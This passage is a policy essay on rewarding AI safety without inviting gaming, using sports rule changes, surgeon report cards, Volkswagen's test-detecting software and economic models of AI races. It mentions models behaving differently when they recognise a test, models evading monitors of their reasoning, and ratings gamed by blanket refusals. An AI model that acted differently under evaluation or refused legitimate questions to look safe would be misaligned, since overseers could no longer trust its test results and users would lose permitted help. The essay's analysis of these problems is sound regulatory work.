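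Organisers can encourage attacking play without changing the points system. In 2024 the Champions League, Europe's top club competition, replaced its groups of four with a single table of 36 teams. Csató and Winkelmann report that the share of draws fell from an average of 23% over 21 seasons to 15% over the next two. Their simulations suggest that a win became more valuable relative to a draw, and that about half of the change came from the new table positions teams had to reach. Two seasons are too few for a reliable test, but the result suggests that where regulators set a threshold for AI developers can matter as much as the reward for passing it.

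### Judo's free penalty

Economists call fouls of this kind sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define it as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning. It pays if

increase in the chance of winning × gap between the winner's and loser's prizes > expected cost

If sabotage raises a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, it is worth 5 when the prize is 100 and 10 when the prize is 200. Football's rule-makers increased the reward for winning relative to drawing. Judo's rule-makers instead reduced what competitors lost by sabotaging their opponents.

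A judo fighter who illegally blocks an attack, for example by bending back an opponent's finger to break a grip, receives a penalty. Before 2009, a fighter's first penalty gave the opponent the lowest possible score. The sport's governing body then abolished that score, and the first penalty became only a warning. The consequences of later penalties stayed the same, and a fighter still lost the fight on the fourth.

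Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, compared all 1,422 fights at the world championships before and after the change.

| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fighters with no penalty** | 66.3% | 42.3% |
| **Fighters with one penalty** | 23.7% | 27.4% |
| **Fighters with two or more penalties** | 10.0% | 30.3% |
| **Average penalties per fighter in each fight** | 0.46 | 0.99 |
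| **Fights decided by a penalty** | 10.6% | 17.3% |

The share of fighters with two or more penalties tripled, although a calculating fighter should have used the free penalty and then stopped. The first penalty also came about half a minute sooner than before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters used the free penalty at the first sign of trouble and needed others later. Fewer fights ended with a winning throw or hold, and spectators the researchers surveyed at another tournament strongly disliked penalties.

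The average number of penalties had been falling before the change, so an existing trend does not explain the jump. However, there was no unaffected competition to compare with, and some of the increase could be due to stricter refereeing, since referees may have been quicker to penalise a fighter when the first penalty no longer gave away a score.

Weaker fighters committed slightly more of these offences, and fighters committed more of them against strong opponents. Chowdhury and Gürtler find the same pattern in most research on sabotage, because the strongest rival is usually the biggest threat. The best competitors may then hold back early on to avoid becoming targets, or not enter at all.

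Trying to make a contest more equal can also increase sabotage. In British handicap races the better horses carry extra weight, and Chowdhury's earlier study with Alasdair Brown found that jockeys in these races were more likely to bump or obstruct other horses. A sliding allowance for AI research, modelled on Formula One's, could give more developers a realistic chance of winning, and so more reason to interfere with one another.

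### A match that neither team should win

In 2016 a qualifying rule for the European under-17 football championship gave two teams a reason to avoid winning. The eight group winners and the seven best of the eight runners-up qualified. When the organisers compared the runners-up, they ignored each one's match against the bottom team in its group, because some bottom teams might be much weaker than others.

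*When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2020) shows what this meant for Greece and Iceland in their last group match. Each had lost 1–0 to France and drawn 0–0 with Austria. If either won, the loser would finish bottom, and the victory would not count in the comparison of runners-up. The winner would have one point and no goals in that comparison, so it would rank behind Poland, the lowest-ranked runner-up so far, and be eliminated.

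A draw of 2–2 or higher gave the two teams a chance if France beat Austria. Both teams would then move above Austria on goals scored, leaving Austria bottom, and their draw would count. One of them would qualify, and the next tiebreaker favored the team with fewer yellow and red cards. So each team's best plan was to draw and then provoke the other's players into committing fouls.

Csató analyses the incentive but does not show that either team acted on it. Situations like this are rare, which is probably why the rule survived until the 2020 competition, when the organisers began to count every match. The original correction was meant to make the comparison fairer. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by discounting safety results from easy tests, if developers' choices affected which tests counted as easy.

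### The same rule in different leagues

In *New rules, old habits*, Ricou (2026) examined rule changes across 101 leagues in seven sports. The new rules generally had their intended effect. After five European ice hockey leagues switched to overtime with three skaters a side, the odds of settling a tied game before a shootout rose by 71%. A clock that limits the time between pitches shortened baseball games in all four leagues tested.

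The size of the response varied, often in line with a league's past behaviour. From 2020, football leagues began to let teams make five substitutions a match instead of three. Under the old limit, teams in Portugal had used all three in 95% of matches, but teams in Scotland had done so in only 76%. Every league made more substitutions under the new limit, and the 14 top leagues kept almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.89 between their old and new rankings (1 would mean an identical order). A prediction that 12 second divisions would also largely keep their order, written before anyone had collected their records, held with a correlation of 0.73. In other sports, however, leagues kept their order in only four of eight tests.

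Ricou recommends comparing each league with its own past over several seasons. Most football leagues made about three quarters of their eventual increase in substitutions in the first season, so that season's data were informative but incomplete. The study does not test causation, and many of its comparisons involve only a few leagues. Still, it suggests that an average across all AI developers could hide a company that barely responded to a new rule.

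Sports clubs have also disputed rules that favour incumbents. Clubs in England's Premier League voted three times in 2020 against allowing five substitutions, partly because they feared the change would help clubs with deeper squads.

### The kickoff that became safer and then more common

The National Football League (NFL), the top league in American football, redesigned its kickoff in 2024 to make the play safer and more exciting. Players used to run at each other from a long distance on kickoffs, and the collisions caused many concussions. To avoid these collisions, the league had encouraged touchbacks, in which nobody returns the kick and the receiving team starts from a fixed spot. By 2023, teams were returning only about 22% of kickoffs.

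Under the new design, most players from the two teams line up close together, so they have less room to build up speed before they collide. VAVEL's *NFL Dynamic Kickoff Rules Explained* (2026) also describes a 20-yard landing zone for the ball and a freeze on movement in the area where the receiving team's blockers line up.

The league adopted the design for a one-season trial. The return rate rose to about 33%, and the league reported a 43% fall in the concussion rate on kickoffs. But teams still often kicked for a touchback, which gave their opponents the ball at the 30-yard line. In 2025 the league made the design permanent and moved that spot to the 35, which gave opponents five more yards on a touchback. The return rate rose to roughly three quarters.

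Concussions "dramatically increased in 2025" after the second change, according to Florio (2026), in *New CTE study shines a brighter light on the "dynamic" kickoff*. This could happen even if the new play is safer, because returns rose from 22 per 100 kickoffs in 2023 to 75 in 2025. If each return were 40% less dangerous than in 2023, 75 returns would carry the same risk as 45 old ones, about double the 2023 total. Each return would have to be about 71% safer just to keep concussions from rising.

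The kickoff redesign brought back returns. *2026 season has seen the most kickoff return yards ever* (Alper, 2026) reports record return yardage for the first two weeks of a season. The redesign also worked as a safety measure in its trial year, but the league then erased that gain by making returns much more common. The same could happen in AI if regulators certified a model as safer per use and companies responded by deploying it far more widely. Regulators would need to track the total number of incidents as well as the rate per use.

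The NFL has also tightened enforcement. For 2026 it moved four officials to the receiving team's goal line to watch for illegal blocks on returns (Football Zebras, *New kickoff mechanics designed to catch illegal blocks*, 2026). It also introduced a three-strike policy for dangerous tackles, according to *Here's what to know about the NFL season* (Sullivan, 2026).

### Rewards for being ahead

A regulator can learn a lot from a trial like this if it runs another when it changes the reward. In 2024 the league tested the new formation with a touchback at the 30, so the trial could not show what would happen with the touchback at the 35. Trials of AI rules would also need to last longer than one season, because a developer may release only a few important models in a year and could behave unusually well while officials are watching.

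Before trying a rule, officials can work out on paper what it rewards each competitor for doing, as with the three-point rule. They should do this separately for developers that are ahead, level and behind. Suppose a government contract worth 30 goes to whichever of two developers has the better safety score, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning it. If the leader publishes a safety method that lets its rival catch up, its chance falls to 50%, and the expected value of the contract to it falls from 21 to 15. A contest meant to reward safety would then discourage a company from sharing the methods that Amodei hopes rivals will copy.

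Del Corral and colleagues draw on the economist Edward Lazear's theory that sabotage arises because rewards depend only on relative performance. If the government paid 15 to every developer that met a fixed standard, the leader would lose nothing by helping its rival meet it. The total cost would be the same if both succeeded. The choice between a ranking and a fixed standard depends on whether officials worry more about developers holding one another back or stopping at the minimum.

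If regulators choose a ranking, they also have to police harm to rivals. A developer could make misleading complaints about a competitor's model, steal its research or withhold a warning about a shared weakness. Experience in judo suggests that regulators should penalise even the first offence. The form of the punishment matters too. Del Corral and colleagues note that sending a footballer off can spoil the match for spectators, and suggest a penalty kick or a temporary exclusion instead. A regulator that banned a developer's model for sabotage might hurt the customers who relied on it, whereas a fine paid to the injured rival would not.

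Adding inspectors may not be enough to reduce violations. When North American ice hockey added a second referee to some games, researchers found no fall in recorded fouls, although two referees may have noticed a larger share of them. After English football made tackles from behind punishable by dismissal in 1998, dismissals did not increase but cautions for lesser offences did, which suggests that players switched to milder fouls. This switch may have been an improvement, but a regulator that counted only the most serious violations would have missed it.

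### Why leagues have an easier job

Some sports leagues are closed, while others replace their weakest clubs each year. *How League Structure Shapes Behaviour* (Tena, 2025) studies Mexico and South Korea, which switched between these systems. Under either system, the league decides who may compete, and a club that refuses to follow the rules cannot keep playing for the same title. A government can exclude an AI developer from its own market, but it cannot stop the developer's foreign rivals from building models elsewhere.

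Match officials also watch play as it happens, and a foul in football usually affects only one match. But a developer that sabotages a rival might keep its lead long after a regulator finds out.

Leagues can also correct their mistakes quickly. The NFL changed its touchback rule after one season without having to amend a statute. Even so, the flawed under-17 rule lasted four years. A flawed AI law could last much longer, and some proposals would make correction harder than necessary. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, only Congress could lower the computing threshold if it turned out to be too high.

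## Whether safety can be measured without being gamed

Rules for AI rely on many measures, including the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, the grades in ratings, the scores in tenders, and the numbers at which capability limits require training to stop. Critics expect developers to improve these numbers without making their models safer. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. But a regulator with no measure cannot reward a careful developer, so a flawed measure may still be worth having, depending on what developers neglect to score well.

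### Rewarding one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the problem for an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, for example, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. The more the employer pays for the measured task, the more effort the worker takes away from the others. Sometimes a fixed salary works better than any bonus.

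Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers. Some work on dangers that an official test covers, and the rest work on dangers it doesn't. For either kind of danger, *n* researchers prevent 10√*n* units of expected harm, so each additional researcher prevents less than the one before.

| | Researchers on tested dangers | Researchers on untested dangers | Harm prevented, tested | Harm prevented, untested | Total |
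|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No reward for the score** | 10 | 10 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| **Reward, same staff** | 16 | 4 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| **Reward, six new hires** | 16 | 10 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 71.6 |

If the developer responds to the reward by moving six people, its score improves but the public is less safe. If it hires six more people instead, the public is safer. A regulator who looks only at the test sees the same improvement in both cases.

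If the measure is accurate, Holmström and Milgrom's result for the best reward comes down to

R = B₁ − kB₂

Here B₁ is the value of a little more work on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more work on the unmeasured one, and *k* is how much unmeasured work the developer drops for each extra unit of measured work. If the developer only moves people from unmeasured to measured work, *k* is 1. Starting from an even split, B₁ and B₂ are equal, so the best reward in that case is zero. If the developer hires new people for the measured work instead, *k* is 0 and the best reward is the full value of that work. Good safety researchers are scarce, so *k* is probably well above zero for AI developers, at least in the short run.

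Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A regulator could similarly require developers to fund a separate team to work on dangers that have no test yet, although a developer could still put its weakest researchers on that team.

### Surgeons, carmakers and Volkswagen

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing, for each hospital and surgeon, how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery. A surgeon can improve that figure by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. Both states adjusted for patients' health, but a surgeon who examines a patient can spot risks that the adjustment misses.

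In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and three co-authors compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with similar patients elsewhere, using data from 1987 to 1994. After the two states began publishing report cards on heart surgery, surgeons shifted their operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. Difficult cases also became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which was a benefit, but the researchers concluded that the report cards did more harm than good over those years. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of the Pennsylvania heart surgeons who replied said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

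Hospitals supplied the data for the adjustment too. From 1989 to 1991, the share of New York's bypass patients they recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%. More careful record-keeping may explain part of the rise, but every extra diagnosis made a surgeon's results look better. Supporters of the report cards point out that adjusted deaths in New York fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. The comparison with other states is better evidence, because it does not depend on how sick New York's hospitals said their patients were, but it ends in 1994, too early to show whether surgery kept improving.

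An AI developer can game a safety rating by having its model refuse difficult questions. If the rating counts how often the model gives dangerous help with biology, the developer can improve its score by blocking every question about viruses, including those from people who make vaccines.

Carmakers gamed their test in a less harmful way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's corner crash test at first covered only the driver's side. In 2016 the institute ran it on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned that rating again. The Toyota RAV4's structure was pushed in about 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's. The rating misled buyers who were concerned about a passenger's safety. But carmakers seem to have added protection for drivers without taking any from passengers, so *k*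 was close to zero and the test still did some good.

Volkswagen improved its diesel cars' emissions test results without reducing their emissions on the road. Software in about 11 million cars worldwide recognised a laboratory test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

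### Perplexity as a speed limit

A capability limit gives a developer a reason to make its model look weak. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on rising limits, and the measure OpenAI has suggested for them has this problem.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it gets rewards for good answers and finished tasks. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts. A model that always gives a probability of one half to the next fragment of text, or token, that actually appears has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. If the probability is a quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, called the loss. For *N* tokens to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N,

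loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N, and perplexity = e^loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of AI's abilities come from learning to predict text, which later techniques mainly harness. If that is right, perplexity alone can track progress towards dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when its models began to solve open mathematical problems.

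Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

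Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

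| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.90 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | about 0.90 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) interprets OpenAI's graph similarly. By this measure, GPT-5.2 had barely improved on GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure looks more useful now than it would have a year ago.

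Kaplan also thinks that developers could evade the limit at almost no cost by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss but leave the model just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge.

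Even honest developers would be hard to compare. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.8 on the same word, the one that splits the word into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and the one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Each company also measures loss on its own private code. But researchers can adjust for the number of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared set of test data.

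Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that he considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make each new model more dangerous for its level of ability. Kaplan has a possible bias, since he works for Anthropic and a limit on pretraining might suit it less well than its competitor OpenAI, but the figures in the table are about OpenAI's own models.

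Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would escape the limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress outside pretraining was thus about 52% as fast as total progress, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the developers of the 19 models were free to improve pretraining too, while developers under a limit could use more of their researchers and computers for everything else.

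Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. They regard it as incomplete rather than harmful, and expect that a working standard could later cover other kinds of training. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use. If the limit then rose or a company broke it, capabilities could jump. They would therefore also restrict research on those methods, though this would be much harder to check than compliance with a numerical limit.

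Training compute, the measure that American laws already use, has the same weakness. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around the scale of pretraining were losing their basis as companies turned to other methods. Kaplan has now disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not cover those models. Anthropic's training methods had become more efficient, so it did not need to game the threshold.

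### How well safety tests predict behaviour in use

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Capability scores have a clear advantage over loss because customers buy models for their capability. A developer could worsen a model's loss without putting off customers, but making the model do badly on public tests to stay under a limit would also make the product look bad. This deterrent doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, which could do the most to speed up research.

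The index in Kaplan's comparison can estimate a model's score from any subset of its tests, according to a summary titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This helps researchers because few models have been run on every test. If a regulator uses the index, someone other than the developer should choose the subset.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their scores. This matters more for safety than for marketing. A model that fails a test of dangerous skills is probably below the danger level, but once models pass, the test can no longer show how far above that level they are. A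 METR researcher makes this point in the title of a post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

Developers' own safety policies depend on these tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would create intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic training make biological weapons. Evaluators can test for that ability by having novices rehearse the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and comparing how many succeed. A trial like this is much closer to real misuse than an exam, but it is too slow and expensive for developers to repeat for every new version.

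Bengio and colleagues concluded in their February 2026 report that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risks it will pose in use. This is partly because models can behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen's software did the same, but a model can do it without any engineer having planned it. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse as the main methods of checking models' alignment keep getting weaker and models become still more aware of being tested.

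Bad results are more informative than good ones. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can and sometimes will, whereas one that behaves well may have done so because it recognised the test. Regulators can reasonably stop a release because of a bad result, but they have much less reason to give a developer a contract or legal protection because of a good one.

### Which defences AI evaluators can use

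The crash-test institute dealt with one-sided cars by starting to rate the passenger's side in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned the top rating. AI evaluators can do better, because they do not have to announce a test years ahead. Suppose the evaluator in the example with 20 researchers tosses a coin to decide which of the two kinds of danger to test, after the developer has assigned its staff. The developer then gains equally from working on either and goes back to an even split. Evaluators can use secrecy and chance now, but these work only for dangers that somebody knows how to test.

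European regulators responded to the Volkswagen scandal by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic. Outside evaluators can partly replicate this for AI by testing a released model unannounced through a normal customer account, which prevents the developer from preparing a special version. They cannot see what the model does for other customers or access internal models. Embedded evaluators could do both if their agreements allowed it, and Kaplan wants them to verify the measurements. OpenAI's proposals are weaker on this point. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays mentions outside checks, so each company would evaluate itself.

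Counting actual harm is harder to game than any test, but serious AI accidents are too rare to show which developers are safer. Suppose a fast developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.2% chance. After five years, the fast developer still has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the careful one has a 99% chance. Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but developers mostly report these themselves, so a company that looks less hard for them will report fewer.

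Incident counts would also need to be adjusted for difficulty, since a developer whose agents guard hospital networks will have more serious incidents than one whose agents write advertisements. Without this adjustment, developers would have a reason to stop serving hospitals. New York eventually stopped counting heart patients in shock, who were the most likely to die, in its published results for one common procedure, and doctors there became more willing to treat them. AI evaluators are far from being able to make such an adjustment, because they have no agreed way to measure how risky a use is and the records they would need belong to the developers.

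None of these defences removes the need to punish deliberate deception. Volkswagen's deception cost it more than $30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

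## Whether any penalty or reward can outweigh the value of arriving first

Volkswagen's deception cost it more than $30 billion, but a developer that expected to earn trillions by reaching some level of AI first might accept that loss. In the two-developer example, doubling the prize raised the penalty needed from 20 to 50. Economists have built formal models of races in which the prize is large and a catastrophe would hurt every competitor. These models show which facts about the race determine whether a penalty or reward could work, although they cannot measure the prize.

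Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a fixed ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. If abilities range from 0 to 1, no team knows any team's ability (even its own), and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, then two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If each team instead values a rival's success half as much as its own, the risk falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

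If both teams in this race can see each other's ability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But each team chooses only once, so neither can respond if it sees the other slow down.

### Racing for a prize worth less than the danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt every firm. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

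An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for each of two firms, and AGI is worth 60 to the firm that builds it first. If one firm races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so the other firm expects to lose 50 by staying out. If the other firm joins, the chance rises to 52%, but it wins the prize in half of the cases without a catastrophe, so it expects to lose only about 38. Both firms may therefore race, although neither would lose anything if both stayed out. Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part.

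Limits on resources can backfire in this model. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, it also makes AGI safer because firms can do more safety work alongside their research, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A regulator would have to know whether the market was above or below that size, and nobody has measured this. The warning applies less to Lifland's proposed cap on computing power for AI research, if officials could distinguish safety research from other AI research and exempt it.

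*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds that a larger potential catastrophe does not restrain the race at all. Both competitors suffer the same loss, D, whichever of them causes it. When a developer compares deploying its system now with waiting, D appears on both sides and cancels out, so only the prize affects the decision. Tan's two remedies are a private liability of 2D, which would make the developer pay for the harm to both competitors, and sharing enough of the prize to make second place acceptable.

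In Tan's model, a penalty can outweigh the value of arriving first, but it has to be as large as the harm from the catastrophe. Tan argues that the threat would deter developers even if no court survived to collect. This is hard to accept, because a company that loses everything in a catastrophe has nothing left to pay with. Weil's near-miss damages would at least apply while the company could still pay.

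The cancellation also depends on the strong assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. In the invented example, joining the race raises the risk by two percentage points. If a firm would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead of 100, it expects to lose about 506 by joining and 500 by staying out, so it stays out. A large shared danger can therefore deter a developer that believes its own restraint lowers the risk even slightly.

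### When developers might slow down without a penalty

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger until the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, the firms face a hazard, a monthly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

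Suppose a month of full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 2%, a month of its rival's progress lowers it by 1%, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each makes an extra half-month of progress every month. This raises each firm's profit by only 0.5%, because its own extra progress adds 1% and its rival's subtracts 0.5%. A firm that slowed down alone would give up the full 1%.

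| Hazard from racing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5% a month** | Both firms race |
| **From 0.5% to 1% a month** | Both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
| **Above 1% a month** | The firms can keep pace with safety, and constant racing is no longer stable |

In general, the two cut-offs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the gain from a firm's own progress, and β is the loss from its rival's progress. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the cut-offs in the example would fall to 0.1% and 0.2%. Paying for faster safety research can therefore partly replace a penalty.

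Below the lower cut-off, a regulator has to change how much firms gain from racing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses, which is the aim of liability. Between the cut-offs, firms already prefer pacing but lack confidence in each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. Their answers fit this middle range, although they gave up nothing by saying so.

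Confidence depends on what each firm can see. If a new model stays secret for six months, a firm in the example that broke a truce could gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. Within the middle range, pacing can survive only if this delay in detection is short enough. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay, but only if their agreements let them report on unreleased models.

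A companion paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger grows far out of proportion to the profit. They may race until disaster if they find out slowly enough, or if each doubts that the other is rational. Better monitoring does not always help, because when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race became more dangerous when competitors could see that a rival was close behind, which is very different from seeing that it has stopped.

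Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly find that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable once the perceived downside of accelerating outweighs the advantage of being first, though both may still race. Tan replies that this describes a choice made before the race begins, and that today each competitor already assumes its rival will accelerate. If Tan is right, a regulator has to change competitors' expectations as well as their payoffs.

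### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three developers. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. The risk of catastrophe grows with capability and the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe destroys the value of all three companies. Otherwise, each keeps a basic value, and one wins a prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

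These inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan takes the racing pace of 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract developers if the race were this fast and dangerous, but it cannot show that real developers race because of the prize.

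| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three developers race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Common rule that adds at most 12 months** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| **Each developer bears all the danger its research adds** | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| **Arriving early no longer helps win the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
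| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three developers together. It leaves out harm to everybody else and what customers would lose by waiting almost six years for better AI.

Racing developers go so much faster because they demand far more safety in return for a delay. Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole period, and a racing developer accepts another month only if that month reduces the total by at least

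Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule it is only r, or 0.25 points, because no developer gains on a rival and the developers take all of the danger into account.

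The two middle rows of the table show separately the possible effects of liability and of changing the prize. Liability that made each developer pay for all the danger it imposed on the others would cut the risk from 75% to 33%. Removing the reward for speed instead would cut it to 12%. How much of the problem is due to the contest depends on the order of the two changes. Removing the reward for speed accounts for 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but 39% if it is done second.

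One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If a single developer cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Gan's formulas also imply that the developer's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause when safety lagged behind, and that Jared Kaplan said unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. In Gan's scenario, restraint would help a great deal by lowering the risk 18 percentage points, but the developer that held back would bear most of the commercial cost.

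Audits alone, such as those in the White House accord, also achieve little in this model, because they leave the gain from speed unchanged. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe under racing would fall from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if developers also coordinated their research. The racing developers undo part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. But that leaves no computing power for customers, and real developers need customers to pay for their computers. Gan leaves this revenue out of the developers' payoffs, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would offset the extra safety work.

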